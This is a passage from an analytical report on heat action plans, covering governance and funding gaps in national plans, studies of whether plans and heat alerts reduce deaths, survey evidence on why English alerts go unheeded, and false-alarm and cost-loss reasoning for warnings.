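The account of Kishtwar's procedures comes from *An Assessment of Heat Action Plans* (2025), which a team at Duke University wrote for the Global Heat Health Information Network and two United Nations bodies. The team set out to compare 12 countries but found no public heat plan for six of them, including Egypt, Bangladesh and South Korea. It assessed national and local plans from the other six (Australia, Canada, France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States) against nine criteria, such as early warning, coordination and long-term planning.

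The plans were strongest on warnings and weaker on much of what should follow them. A common problem was single-sector governance, where a health ministry plans for health services and leaves out transport, power or housing. The *Extreme Heat Risk Governance Framework and Toolkit* (2025), a related guide from the same network and its partners, gives the example of a city that opens cooling centres without involving the health authority or the electricity company.

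England's plan is mainly a health plan, and other public services can suffer as a result. Howard Boyd, Longman and Douglas (2026), in *A heat circuit breaker for the UK*, quote a police sergeant who described officers finishing their shifts exhausted and returning to overheated offices. A plan that relies on police in an emergency has to keep them fit for work. The Duke team preferred the plan from the Australian state of Victoria, which gives separate tasks to the health, environment and transport departments, but wanted more detail on when and how the departments would carry them out.

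Most of the plans did not address funding needs, and the team warned that even well-designed plans could stall without money. According to England's plan, its objectives for 2026–27 depend on the resources its partners receive. A care home that cannot afford an extra shift gains little from an instruction to assess staffing at the yellow level.

The third gap was a lack of detail about where people are most at risk. Nearly every plan named vulnerable groups, such as older people, but only the plan for Tucson, Arizona, identified specific high-risk areas. At amber, a council is supposed to mobilise volunteers, but if it knows only that older people are vulnerable, it cannot tell the volunteers which streets to visit first.

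The team judged only documents, so its assessment doesn't show what agencies did in a heatwave. For example, the team gave full marks for coordination to plans with clear roles for at least seven agencies, but a long list is easy to write, and a city with four reliable agencies may respond better. The United Kingdom's plan earned praise for its timelines, defined responsibilities and health metrics, but it is much vaguer about local delivery than that praise suggests. Its schedule includes only one local activity, keeping local plans up to date with the alert system, and lists the accountable organisation as "N/A".

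The plan's indicators have a similar gap. They cover alerts, webinar registrations and survey replies, then deaths and years of life lost, but provide little evidence of whether care homes and hospitals carried out their tasks in between.

In June 2026, while the Met Office's red warning was still in force, Morning Star's *'Conditions are awful': NHS not ready for extreme weather, physicians warn* (2026) reported a survey by the Royal College of Physicians. In it, 58% of members felt that their workplace was unprepared for extreme weather, and some staff reported that machines used to treat cancer had stopped working in the heat. The survey recorded opinions and covered more than heat, so it cannot show how many hospitals failed to follow their plans. The broken machines are more concrete evidence of what can go wrong. UKHSA's summary card for hospitals lists tasks for patients, staff, rooms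 and medicines, but none for keeping treatment equipment cool, so a hospital could have completed every task on the card and still had to turn cancer patients away.

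## Whether heat action plans reduce deaths

Heat action plans probably save lives, but estimates of the share of heat deaths they prevent range from almost none to more than half. Some of this variation reflects differences between places, but much of it comes from how researchers estimate the number of people who would have died without a plan, which nobody can observe.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

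The simplest method is to compare deaths in a hot spell before a plan with deaths in a similar one afterwards. For the French summer of 2006, researchers calculated that heat would have caused 6,452 extra deaths without the new national plan. The actual number was 2,065, and they credited the plan with the difference. In Chicago, extra deaths fell from 700 in the heatwave of 1995 to 114 in an equally extreme one in 1999.

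*Evaluating the effectiveness of heat warning systems* (Toloo, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) screened 571 papers and found only seven that measured how warnings affected health. Six reported fewer deaths than expected, and the seventh, from Florence, was inconclusive. None could show that the warnings were the cause. Shanghai, for example, had more hot days in 2003 than in 1998 and fewer deaths, but living conditions there had changed drastically in between. In St Louis, extra deaths rose from 27 in 1995 to 36 in 1999, which the reviewers attributed to a more intense heatwave in a city that was well prepared both times. That may be right, but a milder heatwave could just as easily explain a fall in deaths.

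Other changes can distort the comparison in either direction. As air conditioning spreads and people get used to warmer summers, hot days become less deadly with or without a plan, so the comparison overstates the plan's effect. An ageing population makes hot days deadlier, which can make a useful plan appear to achieve nothing.

Many European governments adopted heat action plans because of the summer of 2003, so that summer falls at the end of the "before" period in before-and-after comparisons. The next few summers would almost certainly look better than the worst on record, whatever governments did. Toloo and colleagues add that the French still remembered 2003 vividly in 2006 and may have taken more care for that reason alone.

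A simple before-and-after comparison can prove little about whether a heat action plan reduces deaths. *The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe* (Urban, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of nine cities, in which the risk from heat fell after 2003 in Rome and Paris, which had adopted plans, but also in Athens, which had not. The risk did not fall significantly in Budapest, Valencia or London, which had also adopted plans.

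The most striking before-and-after result comes from Ahmedabad, where a 2018 study by Hess and colleagues estimated that deaths from all causes on the hottest days fell by 30–40% after the city introduced its plan, and that 2,380 deaths were avoided (cited in Sobhaninia, Meerow and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the implementation and effectiveness of heat action plans (Version 1.0)*). A heat plan can cut all deaths on those days by 30% only if heat causes at least 30% of them, which requires a relative risk of 1.43 or more. At 1.43, the plan would have to prevent every heat death. The risk may well be higher in a very hot city with little air conditioning, but the estimate still makes little allowance for other changes in Ahmedabad over the same years.

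### What difference-in-differences adds

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that received a measure with the change in a group that did not. Heat plans usually cover a whole city at once, so there is often no untreated group of people. But the plans are active only on hot days, so researchers can use the other days of the same summers as the comparison.

Benmarhnia, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *A Difference-in-Differences Approach to Assess the Effect of a Heat Action Plan*, did this for Montreal, which introduced its plan in 2004. The plan's first active level began when the temperature passed 30 °C and brought public advice and extra precautions in health facilities. The researchers sorted summer days from 2000 to 2007 into those hot enough to activate the plan and those that were not, including days before the plan existed. The average numbers of deaths per day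 were:

| | 2000–2003 | 2004–2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot days | 44 | 39 | −5 |
| Other summer days | 39 | 36 | −3 |
| Extra deaths on hot days | 5 | 3 | −2 |

After the plan began, deaths fell by five a day on hot days. They also fell by three a day in ordinary weather, when the plan was not active, so only two of the five could be due to the plan. After adjusting for the month, week and day, Benmarhnia and colleagues estimated 2.52 fewer deaths per hot day. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 more deaths to 5.38 fewer. A reduction of 5.38 would exceed all the extra deaths per hot day before the plan. The interval is wide because there were only 39 hot days before 2004 and 36 after.

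The results were clearer for the people most at risk. The gap in hot-day deaths between people over and under 65 shrank by 2.44 a day, and the gap between the least and most educated neighbourhoods shrank by 2.48. Both intervals exclude zero. Counting heat over several consecutive days raised the overall estimate to 4.87 deaths a day. Allowing for people who would have died within about two weeks anyway lowered it to 1.87.

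They also reran the analysis as if the plan had started in 2000 or in 2002. A clear "effect" for either false date would have meant that the method was picking up something other than the plan. Neither date produced one, which is reassuring, but there were so few hot days that the check could easily have missed a modest bias.

Comparing hot days with ordinary ones controls for anything that changes deaths on all days alike, such as better hospital care, but not for changes that matter only in the heat. If thousands of Montreal households had bought air conditioners in 2004, deaths would have fallen only on hot days, as they would with a successful plan. Benmarhnia and colleagues limited this risk by studying only four years on either side of the start date, which is also why they had so few hot days.

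### The largest European study

Urban and colleagues used far more data, covering daily deaths and temperatures in 102 locations in 14 European countries between 1990 and 2019. They estimated how the risk of death rose with temperature in each location, separately for every three-year period. They then combined these curves in a single model to estimate how much the risk changed once a country had a plan, after allowing for a long-term trend in each region of Europe. They used that estimate to compare heat deaths after the plans began with the number the model predicted for the same years without plans.

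On the hottest 5% of days in the warm season, heat action plans were associated with 25.2% fewer deaths attributable to heat (95% confidence interval 19.8 to 31.9%). That is 1.8 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people, or about 14,550 fewer deaths in total across all the locations since their plans began.

The allowance for trends matters because the relative risk on very hot days fell in southern Europe from 2.03 in 1990–1992 to 1.48 in 2017–2019, while in northern Europe it rose from 1.09 to 1.32. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made Spain's plan look more effective than it was and Finland's look harmful.

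But the model assumes that each region's risk changed in a straight line. If people became much more careful straight after 2003 and then changed little, a straight line would miss the sudden drop, and the estimated effect of the plans, which started at about the same time, would include part of it. When Urban and colleagues left out the summer of 2003, the reduction shrank to 15.2% (4.1 to 23.7%), so two-fifths of the estimated benefit depends on that summer. Leaving it out also removes some of the best evidence on what extreme heat does to people without a plan. The lower figure still seems safer for planners to use.

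The study's percentages for each country are easy to misread because the main model estimates a single Europe-wide effect of having a plan and applies it to each country's own risk curve. That effect lowers the relative risk on very hot days by about a tenth in every country. Where the relative risk is 2.0, it falls to 1.8 and the attributable fraction falls from 50% to 44%, so heat deaths drop by about 11%. Where the relative risk is only 1.3, the same cut lowers the attributable fraction from 23% to 15%, so heat deaths drop by 37%.

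This probably explains why the estimated reduction is 43% in Finland and 10% in Portugal, although Portugal has one of the two highest-scoring plans in the study and Finland has alerts with no follow-up actions. The national figures mostly reflect how dangerous heat already was in each country, so they are of little use for comparing the plans.

### Two German results that seem to conflict

Urban and colleagues report 20.6% fewer heat deaths in Germany. In *Assessing the effectiveness of the heat health warning system in preventing mortality*, Feldbusch, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found no reduction in the country's 15 largest cities. The epidemiologist Veronika Huber worked on both studies.

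Feldbusch and colleagues used difference-in-differences on deaths in 15 German cities from 1993 to 2020, comparing warning days with other days before and after the German Weather Service introduced heat warnings in 2005. For the earlier years, they trained an algorithm to identify the days on which the service would probably have issued a warning. They detected no effect of the warnings on deaths on hot days (ratio 1.00, interval 0.98 to 1.01).

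Urban and colleagues count only deaths that heat causes, whereas Feldbusch and colleagues count every death on a hot day, most of which heat did not cause. Even a very useful plan therefore barely changes the total that Feldbusch and colleagues measure. For example, if heat raises deaths from 100 to 110 and a plan prevents a quarter of the extra ten, deaths fall from 110 to 107.5, a ratio of 0.977.

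The table gives this ratio for three levels of heat danger and for the reductions that Urban and colleagues report with 2003 excluded, for Germany, and for all locations.

| Heat raises deaths by | Plan prevents 15.2% of heat deaths | Plan prevents 20.6% | Plan prevents 25.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| 10% | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| 15% | 0.980 | 0.973 | 0.967 |

The German figure of 20.6% falls inside Feldbusch and colleagues' interval if hot days raise deaths by 5% or 10%, but just outside it if they raise deaths by 15%. In the raw data, the cities averaged 31.1 deaths on hot days before 2005 and 26.9 on other days, which suggests that 15% is about right. The change of scale therefore explains most of the conflict, but perhaps not all of it.

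The timing of deaths may explain some of the rest. Urban and colleagues tracked deaths for ten days after each hot day, while Feldbusch and colleagues, in Germany, counted only deaths on the same day. The German results therefore leave out people whom a warning saved from dying later. Some delayed deaths also fall on cooler days without a warning, which makes the comparison less accurate.

The 20.6% figure for Germany is largely the common European effect applied to German risk curves, so it would be much the same even if German warnings had been less effective than the average plan. Feldbusch and colleagues estimated the effect for each German city from that city's own deaths, so theirs is the more direct test.

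However, difference-in-differences requires deaths on hot days and other days to have followed parallel trends before the warnings began, and in eight of the 15 cities they did not. Those eight include Berlin and Hamburg, where deaths on hot days appeared to fall by about 5%. The combined ratio for the other seven cities is 1.01. Individual results ranged from 0.94 in Frankfurt to 1.09 in Duisburg. Heat warnings are unlikely to have increased deaths by 9% in Duisburg, so chance or other local changes must account for part of this spread.

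Feldbusch and colleagues also report a ratio of 0.85 (0.75 to 0.97) after adjusting for population, population density and recreational area, and conclude that the warnings had a small but significant benefit. This conclusion is hard to accept because 0.85 is the model's intercept, its prediction for a city where all three characteristics are zero, and no such city exists. With the characteristics at their average values, the same model gives a ratio of 1.00.

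The German evidence is therefore consistent with warnings preventing perhaps a tenth of heat deaths, or none. It covers warnings, not full heat action plans. Germany had no national guidance on such plans until 2017, and an earlier evaluation found that only six of its 16 states passed the alerts directly to healthcare facilities.

### Italy's programme and its warnings

*Mortality, Temperature, and Public Adaptation Policy* (Pavanello and Valenti, 2025) gives the highest recent estimate. Using monthly deaths in Italian provinces from 1992 to 2019, it estimated that Italy's 2004 national programme reduced the extra mortality on days averaging 30 °C or more by 57%. Urban and colleagues report 11.6% for Italy.

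The gap is probably mainly due to how each study treats the long decline in heat risk. Urban and colleagues subtract southern Europe's downward trend before crediting any effect to a plan. Pavanello and Valenti cannot do this in the same way, because the programme began throughout Italy in the same year, so there was no province without it to compare against. They allow the danger of heat to differ between provinces and months, but they still credit the programme with anything that made heat less deadly across the country after 2004.

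The spread of air conditioning may account for part of the 57% effect. On average, 10% of Italian households had it in the years before the programme for which there are data, and 34% in the years after. Pavanello and Valenti leave it out of their main model because the programme's information campaigns may have persuaded people to buy it, which would make it part of how the programme worked. They therefore describe the 57% as a gross effect. It is an upper limit on what the programme achieved, unless some other change was making heat more dangerous at the same time.

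Their study of the warnings has a better comparison group. Italy started issuing warnings in four cities in 2004 and had reached 27 by 2009, so provinces with warnings can be compared with provinces that did not have them yet or never got them. The warnings were associated with a further reduction of about 22% in the harm from very hot days.

This result is fragile. It loses statistical significance once the model includes air conditioning, and the average effect is not significant when the comparison covers only provinces that eventually received warnings. That smaller comparison estimates a 104% reduction in the fourth to seventh years, which would mean that extreme heat slightly reduced deaths. Such an implausible estimate is a sign that the data include few very hot days.

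Pavanello and Valenti also examined whether hospitals contributed to the programme's effect. They had no data on what hospitals did during heatwaves, so they tested whether the programme worked better in provinces whose hospitals had used their beds more efficiently before 2004. It did not consistently do so. The benefit seemed greater where more people bought newspapers, and they conclude that information contributed more than hospital efficiency.

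The newspaper result is suggestive, but the hospital test is too indirect to support the second half of that conclusion. If every hospital called in extra staff and moved frail patients to cooled wards, and this worked equally well in efficient and inefficient provinces, the test would show no effect. The study also doesn't measure the effect of work outside hospitals, such as the phone calls and visits that about 30% of Italian family doctors volunteer to make to vulnerable patients during heatwaves.

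### What alerts do on their own

Several studies separate the effect of alerts from the effect of heat by comparing about equally hot days with and without an alert. Forecast errors make this possible, because agencies sometimes issue an alert when the heat doesn't arrive or fail to issue one before a hot day.

Feldbusch and colleagues summarise two American studies of this kind by Weinberger and colleagues, one of 20 cities and the other of people aged 65 and over across the country. Neither found that National Weather Service alerts reduced deaths, except in Philadelphia. An earlier study of Philadelphia, which Toloo and colleagues reviewed, estimated that warnings had saved 2.6 lives a day, or 117 in total between 1995 and 1998. It valued those lives at $468 million, against running costs of $210,000. At that ratio, even a small chance that warnings work would justify the expense.

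Heo, Nori-Sarma and colleagues (2019), in *The Use of a Quasi-Experimental Study on the Mortality Effect*, found that heat alerts in South Korea had no effect on deaths across all ages. They found reductions in some subgroups, including children and working-age adults without education. This is weak evidence, because when researchers test many subgroups, a few will usually show an effect by chance.

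The most awkward result for heat alerts comes from Japan, which piloted them in 2020 and extended them nationwide the next year. *Killer Alerts?* (Lusher and Ruberg, 2023) compared regions and days with the same measured heat and found nearly 17% more cases of heat stroke when there was an alert. Deaths among people transported by ambulance rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

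More people may have recognised heat stroke and called for help. Lusher and Ruberg doubt that this explains everything, because severe cases, which need weeks in hospital, also rose, and people that ill would presumably have gone to hospital anyway. Ambulance calls rose overall, so doctors were not just relabelling other illnesses as heat stroke. Phone location data suggest another explanation, that more people left home on alert days. Forecasters may also have issued alerts on days that were more dangerous in ways the recorded heat did not capture. The study does not show that alerts cause deaths, but it is a good reason to check how people respond to them.

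*Heat alerts and emergency department utilization* (Luque-García, Enaworu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 443,106 visits to two emergency departments in San Diego County, California. After adjustment for temperature, visits were 2.1% higher on days with a heat advisory, the lower of two alert levels. On days with the more serious heat warning, visits by people aged 65 and over were 12.7% higher.

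Emergency visits are an ambiguous measure of success. A warning could save lives by keeping people cool, which should reduce visits, or by teaching them to recognise heat illness early, which should increase visits. Deaths are easier to interpret but much rarer, so the confidence intervals in single-city studies often include zero.

*Health-informed early warning interventions for heat stress adaptation in a warming climate* (2026) reports a trial in five communities in Ningbo, China, where heat-related emergency visits were 26% lower during periods with warnings. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which researchers draw lots to decide when each community starts receiving a measure. After three days at 35 °C or more, residents received warnings with personal risk assessments and specific advice by WeChat (a messaging app), text message, automated voice call or public display. The reductions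 were larger with WeChat and voice calls.

Randomisation strengthens the trial because it prevents officials from starting with the communities most likely to benefit. But with only five communities, one unusual neighbourhood could change the result, and the trial has no data on deaths. Its messages also contained much more information than an ordinary public alert, so the 26% is best read as a sign of what a detailed, personal warning might achieve.

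Studies based on forecast errors also get most of their evidence from borderline days, when an alert might or might not have been issued. On the hottest days, when warnings could save the most lives, almost every region has an alert, so there are too few regions without one for comparison. A null result near the alert threshold therefore doesn't rule out a benefit on much hotter days.

### Assigned actions or information alone

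Heat warnings seem to work more by triggering an organised response than by informing people, which is a reason for governments to write an action matrix. Studies in Germany and the United States found little or no effect from alerts that often had no organised response behind them. Montreal's plan assigned tasks and seems to have had more effect.

But studies of full plans and studies of alerts also tend to use different methods. Most of the high estimates for full plans come from comparisons over many years, which can include the effects of air conditioning and other slow changes. Most of the low estimates for alerts come from daily comparisons, which exclude many of those effects but can miss delayed deaths. Montreal is the main case where researchers applied a daily comparison to a full plan, and the interval around the estimated effect just includes zero.

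Urban and colleagues made the most direct attempt to compare basic and advanced plans. They scored each national plan on the actions it contained across eight core elements, using weights that 22 experts helped set, and sorted the plans into three classes. The lowest-scoring plans, from Sweden, Finland, Czechia and Poland, had alerts but no follow-up actions. The plans from the United Kingdom and Portugal scored highest. The difference in effect between the classes was small and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.19).

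Advanced plans may still save more lives than basic ones, because scores like these can hide a difference. They are based on the actions set out in national documents, and Urban and colleagues could not check whether anyone carried out those actions locally. A country may also have a sparse national plan but excellent city plans.

Such errors can make the difference between plans look smaller than it is. Suppose advanced plans prevent 30% of heat deaths and basic plans prevent 15%, but a third of the places in each group belong in the other. The measured reduction would be 25% in the "advanced" group and 20% in the "basic" group. The measured gap would be five percentage points instead of 15, and a study would need far more data to detect it.

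The score is also national and covers only 14 countries, so the 102 locations provide much less information about plan quality than 102 separately scored locations would. The most advanced plans were mostly in southern and western Europe and began soon after 2003, while northern countries adopted basic ones later. A model therefore cannot easily separate the effect of a plan's quality from the effects of its region and starting date.

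Another possible explanation is that the plans are not the main cause of the fall in deaths, so their content matters little. A country usually adopts a plan after a disaster, when journalists, doctors and families have become more aware of the dangers of heat. The data cannot rule out that this awareness saved most of the lives, in which case basic and advanced plans would appear to work equally well.

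Urban and colleagues mention a study that scored provinces within Spain, which avoids many of the differences between countries. It found larger falls in heat deaths where plans were more advanced, although the risk still rose in some provinces with strong plans. Together with the weak results for alerts alone, this slightly favours assigned actions, but it does not show which actions are worth paying for. Kristie Ebi, a public health researcher at the University of Washington, told Seltenrich (2016), in *Montreal’s Strategy for Hot Days*, that hundreds of plans exist but few are designed so that evaluators can link particular components to fewer deaths.

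### Few local governments evaluate their plans

Ten years later, this has changed little. Sobhaninia and colleagues interviewed officials responsible for 11 city, county and state plans, five in the United States and the others in Austria, India, Nepal, Bangladesh and South Africa. Very few of the governments tracked whether they had carried out their plans, and even fewer evaluated whether the plans worked.

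Those that kept track mostly counted activities, such as calls to a heat hotline, visitors to cooling centres or trees planted. An official in Miami-Dade County, Florida, explained that "the drive is so much around showing implementation". King County, Washington, checks progress with its own departments every year, but it cannot track what its 39 local jurisdictions do and has no power to make them act.

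Vienna does more than most cities to evaluate its heat action plan. Each year, the organisations responsible for each action rate how fully they carried it out and how effective it was, using red, yellow and green, and the city uses the ratings to revise its plan. This takes few resources and gives agencies a regular reason to discuss what went wrong. But the organisations are rating their own work, and even an honest agency can wrongly believe that its leaflet saved lives.

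Officials gave several reasons for not measuring results. Hospitals often fail to record that heat contributed to an illness, privacy rules restrict access to detailed health data, and staff have little time left for evaluation after running the programme. Even with good records, it is difficult to trace a fall in deaths to one action among dozens.

Sobhaninia and colleagues have designed a spreadsheet for evaluating heat action plans, the Heat Action Plan Implementation and Effectiveness (HAPIE) tool. For each action, a city chooses one measure of whether it happened and another of whether it made a difference. For tree planting, the first might be the number of trees planted, and the second the temperature of newly shaded streets compared with similar streets that have few trees. The researchers filled in trial versions for Seattle, Vienna, Cape Town and Nepalgunj in Nepal, but none of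 the four cities has yet used the tool to evaluate or revise its plan. Many cities also lack figures from before their plans began, and these are hard to reconstruct now.

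## Why warnings go unheeded

A heat warning saves a life only if it leads someone to do something they would not have done anyway. People may not receive the warning, may not understand it, may think it is meant for somebody else, or may have had so many that they ignore new ones. Officials need to know which problem they face, because sending more warnings might help people who missed the last one but could make people who are already tired of them even less likely to respond.

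### One English survey, reported twice

Much of the recent evidence comes from a survey of 1,097 adults in England. Researchers at the University of East London ran it in August 2025, according to AcademicJobs, a recruitment site that summarised their paper. Khosravi and colleagues report the same number of respondents in their policy brief for the United Nations University, along with interviews with 29 professionals who communicate heat risk.

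The East London paper and the brief almost certainly describe the same survey, so their agreement is not a replication. The UN institute behind the brief, UNU-INWEH, lists the paper as the "support paper" for its press release *UK Heatwave* (2026).

Seven in ten respondents had seen a heat-health alert, and 41% of those took no action to protect themselves. So about as many adults had seen no alert (30%) as had seen one and done nothing (29%), though the headlines were about the second group.

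### Warnings that do not arrive

*Heatwaves* (Khosravi, 2026) reports that older adults, people on lower incomes and people with less education were the least likely to see an alert. Nine in ten of the communicators interviewed used digital channels, which older people use least. Respondents also trusted social media less than any other source of heat information. *Improving Heat Risk Communication in England* (Khosravi, Assan and Scott, 2026) adds that agencies do not always provide translations or easy-read versions.

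Sometimes agencies issue no warning. During a three-day hot spell in July 2024, UKHSA issued yellow alerts for six English regions but none for the North West. UKHSA's *Heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2025) estimates that 71 people there died because of the heat (95% confidence interval 2 to 140).

A survey of the public covers only part of the problem, because many of the people who die in the heat depend on someone else to act. Of the 1,311 heat-associated deaths in England in 2024, 496 occurred in care homes. A resident who hasn't heard about an alert can still be safe if the staff have read it and cooled the room, but a message on the resident's phone would probably not make up for the staff missing it.

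### Warnings that people do not understand

Leistner (2026), in *Around 41% of people who saw UK government heat alerts took no action*, lists the reasons people gave for doing nothing. Nine per cent did not recognise the alert for what it was, 7% were unsure what to do and 5% found it hard to understand. About 30% of all respondents said they knew little or nothing about protecting themselves from heat.

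People seem to misunderstand the lowest alert level most. According to AcademicJobs, 65% of respondents correctly interpreted a red alert, but only 32% correctly interpreted a yellow one. The confusion is understandable, since yellow is the mildest of three colours and the weather may feel pleasant. Yet UKHSA's *What is the impact of climate change and adverse weather on summers* (2026) reports that vulnerable people, often older ones, die during yellow alerts and that many people do not recognise the risk.

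In its coverage of the East London paper, AcademicJobs reports that most heat deaths in England happen during yellow alerts. The paper's survey did not count deaths, and UKHSA's figures do not support "most" as a general rule. Summer 2024 had no amber or red alerts, so all of its heat deaths occurred at lower alert levels, but it was the UK's coolest summer since 2015. UKHSA estimates that one hot spell in June 2026 killed 2,124 people, and every region reached at least amber during it. Khosravi says only that "many" heatwave deaths occur at the lower levels, which the figures do support.

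### Warnings that seem meant for someone else

The most common reason for doing nothing, given by 19%, was not feeling at risk. Mehri Khosravi, the brief's lead author, describes this reaction in the press release, "They read them and think, this isn't about me." The percentages for the four reasons add up to 40, close to the 41% who took no action, so they are probably shares of everyone who had seen an alert. If so, nearly half of those who did nothing did not feel at risk.

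*Gaps in public perceptions of extreme heat highlight UK's lack of preparedness* (Howarth, Zamzow and colleagues, 2025) also found that few people see themselves as at risk. *Public responses to heat health alerts in the United Kingdom* (Taylor, Summers and colleagues, 2022) found that people who trusted heat messages were more likely to protect themselves, and that liking warm weather may make people less willing to do so.

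Some of the 41% who ignored alerts were probably right about their own risk. In 2024, UKHSA found a statistically significant rise in deaths only among people aged 75 and over. The rate was 521 per million among those aged 85 and over, and 111 per million among those aged 75 to 84. A healthy 30-year-old who carries on as normal during a yellow alert is taking a very small risk. The survey's age pattern is worrying, however. Khosravi reports that people aged 18 to 25 were more likely than others to act on a yellow alert, even though older people are at greater risk.

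Among people who had received alerts, the share who reported acting on them rose from 25% for yellow to 42% for amber and 72% for red. But by August 2025 England had issued only one red alert, in 2022, so the red figure must reflect either people's memories of an event three years earlier or their guesses about what they would do.

### Whether people tire of warnings

Neither the 41% who did nothing nor the deaths during yellow alerts are evidence of alert fatigue. Fatigue is a decline in response over many warnings, which a single survey cannot measure. Someone who thinks heat is harmless will ignore their first alert as readily as their twentieth. Overly frequent alerts were not among the four main reasons people gave.

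English death records show no obvious sign of alert fatigue either. England had four hot spells in 2024, all with yellow alerts. If people had grown tired of alerts, the later spells should have been deadlier than their temperatures would suggest. Deaths exceeded the estimates from UKHSA's model by 188 and 204 in the first two spells and fell short of them by 69 and 73 in the last two. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. People also get used to heat as the summer goes on, which could hide some fatigue.

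The next summer was a harder test. UKHSA's *Heat mortality monitoring report, England* for 2025 records amber alerts in every region until 23 June and again in seven regions from 27 June. Deaths were still below the modelled number in all five of that summer's hot spells.

The best-known evidence of fatigue from heat warnings comes from Germany. In *Are Heat Warnings Effective?*, Linsenmeier, Savazzi and Wenz (2025) used forecast errors to compare similarly hot days with and without a warning in the 16 German states between 2005 and 2023. They looked separately at the first, second, third, and later days of each run of warnings, and found a significant effect on deaths only on the first day. They concluded that most of the lives that warnings save are saved on that day, and that people tire of the warnings afterwards.

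This is a weak basis for such a specific conclusion. Long runs of warnings are rarer than short ones, so there is less data on later days, which makes a real effect harder to detect on those days. An effect that is statistically significant on day one but not on day two may be about the same size on both.

There is also a problem with the main model. It estimates the effect of a warning on daily deaths per 100,000 people as:

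effect of a warning = 0.6875 − 0.0202 × T

T is an index of how hot the day feels, in °C. The result is negative, meaning fewer deaths, only above about 34 °C, close to the top of the data's range of 27 to 34.5 °C. Over almost all of that range, days with warnings had more deaths than apparently similar days without them. Linsenmeier and colleagues think forecasters issued warnings on days that were more dangerous in ways the model does not fully capture. They therefore rely on the slope, which implies that deaths rise less steeply with heat when there is a warning. This is reasonable, but it makes the model a poor guide to how many lives a warning saves, let alone on which day. The slope is also strongly significant only when they define a warned state as one where every district had a warning.

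Even if the first-day result is correct, fatigue is only one explanation. A family that moves a grandmother to a cooler room on Monday doesn't need to move her again on Tuesday. Heat also becomes more dangerous as it continues. *Heat and Cold Mortality* (Savazzi, Linsenmeier and Wenz, 2026), a newer analysis of 1,323 German areas, again found that warnings reduce the effect of heat on deaths. It also found that consecutive hot days are up to 45% more lethal than isolated ones. People might therefore respond just as well on the third day and still die in greater numbers.

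### False alarms

Tornado warnings are a better test for a "cry wolf" effect, because many American counties receive them every year and most are false alarms. The evidence is divided. *AWARE* (Melvin and Nguyen, 2025) cites studies in which false alarms were associated with less trust in later warnings and less protective action. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a higher share of false alarms.

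By contrast, in 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the share of false alarms among tornado warnings in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether that person took shelter. Respondents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they are, and their impressions were unrelated to their county's record.

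The two results could both be true, because Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, while Lim and colleagues measured what people said they did, and people may overstate how carefully they behave. But false alarms can only reduce people's trust in a warning system if people notice them, and the surveys suggest that many do not. Planners have good reason to avoid needless warnings, but fear that the public will stop listening is not a good reason to withhold a justified one.

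Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts and similar notices, according to research cited in *Project Hermes* (2026). A doctor may see dozens of these in a shift and quickly learns how many are irrelevant. Overriding an irrelevant alert is the right decision, so the percentages do not measure fatigue directly, but the habit can carry over to an alert that matters. A hospital's duty manager, who receives warnings about heat, staffing, infections and computer faults, is probably more like the doctor than like a household in Alabama.

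Some of this repetition is avoidable. Melvin and Nguyen note that each change to an American emergency alert, such as a later end time or a corrected map, can reach a phone as a new notification. Agencies have also tended to warn areas larger than the one in danger, which gives the people who are warned but not in danger a false alarm. US rules now require alerts on mobile phones to match the target area to within about a tenth of a mile.

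### How often a good warning is wrong

Even an accurate warning system produces many false alarms when danger is rare. The positive predictive value (PPV), or share of warnings that prove correct, depends on how good the system is and on how common the danger is:

PPV = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here s is the share of dangerous days on which the system warns, f is the share of safe days on which it warns, and p is the share of all days that are dangerous.

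Suppose a system catches 90% of dangerous days, warns on 5% of safe days, and operates where 1 day in 20 is dangerous. Over 1,000 days, it catches 45 of the 50 dangerous days and gives false alarms on 47.5 of the 950 safe days. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that are correct, is 45 / 92.5, or about 49%, so someone who follows every warning will find that roughly half are wrong.

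The next table keeps the same system and changes only how common the danger is.

| Dangerous days | Correct warnings per 1,000 days | False alarms per 1,000 days | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 1 in 20 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

When an event is very rare, a warning system still raises about as many false alarms, but there are almost no correct warnings to justify them. An agency that watches for such events therefore needs either an extremely low rate of false alarms or people who will respond to warnings that are usually wrong.

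Overall accuracy is misleading for the same reason. In the 1-in-20 case, the system is right on 94.75% of days, while a system that never issued a warning would be right on 95%.

The calculation is a little too harsh on heat warnings. It counts a warning as a false alarm if the day falls just short of the threshold, even though some people will have died of heat, whereas a tornado that does not form harms nobody.

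### When a warning is worth acting on

Whether a PPV of 49% is good enough depends on what people have to do in response. Economists and weather forecasters use a simple rule for this. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid if the danger came, and p the probability that it comes. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs p × L on average. It is therefore worth acting when:

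p > C / L

This is the cost–loss rule. The table applies it to three organisations, with invented figures.

| Organisation and action | Cost of acting | Loss avoided | Act when probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home adds an extra shift | £300 | £30,000 | 1% |
| Hospital postpones planned operations | £40,000 | £200,000 | 20% |
| Council cancels a festival | £300,000 | £500,000 | 60% |

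A warning from the system described above means that the probability of danger is about 49%. The care home and the hospital should act on it, but the council should not, because the warning is not certain enough to justify such an expensive decision. If the council ignores the warning, the reason is therefore not fatigue or carelessness.

In 1,000 days, the system issues no warning on five dangerous days and 902.5 safe ones, so the probability of danger on a day without a warning is about 0.55%. A precaution worth taking at a lower probability than that, such as keeping a thermometer in every bedroom, should be in place all summer. The warning therefore helps only with decisions whose cost–loss ratio is between 0.55% and 49%.

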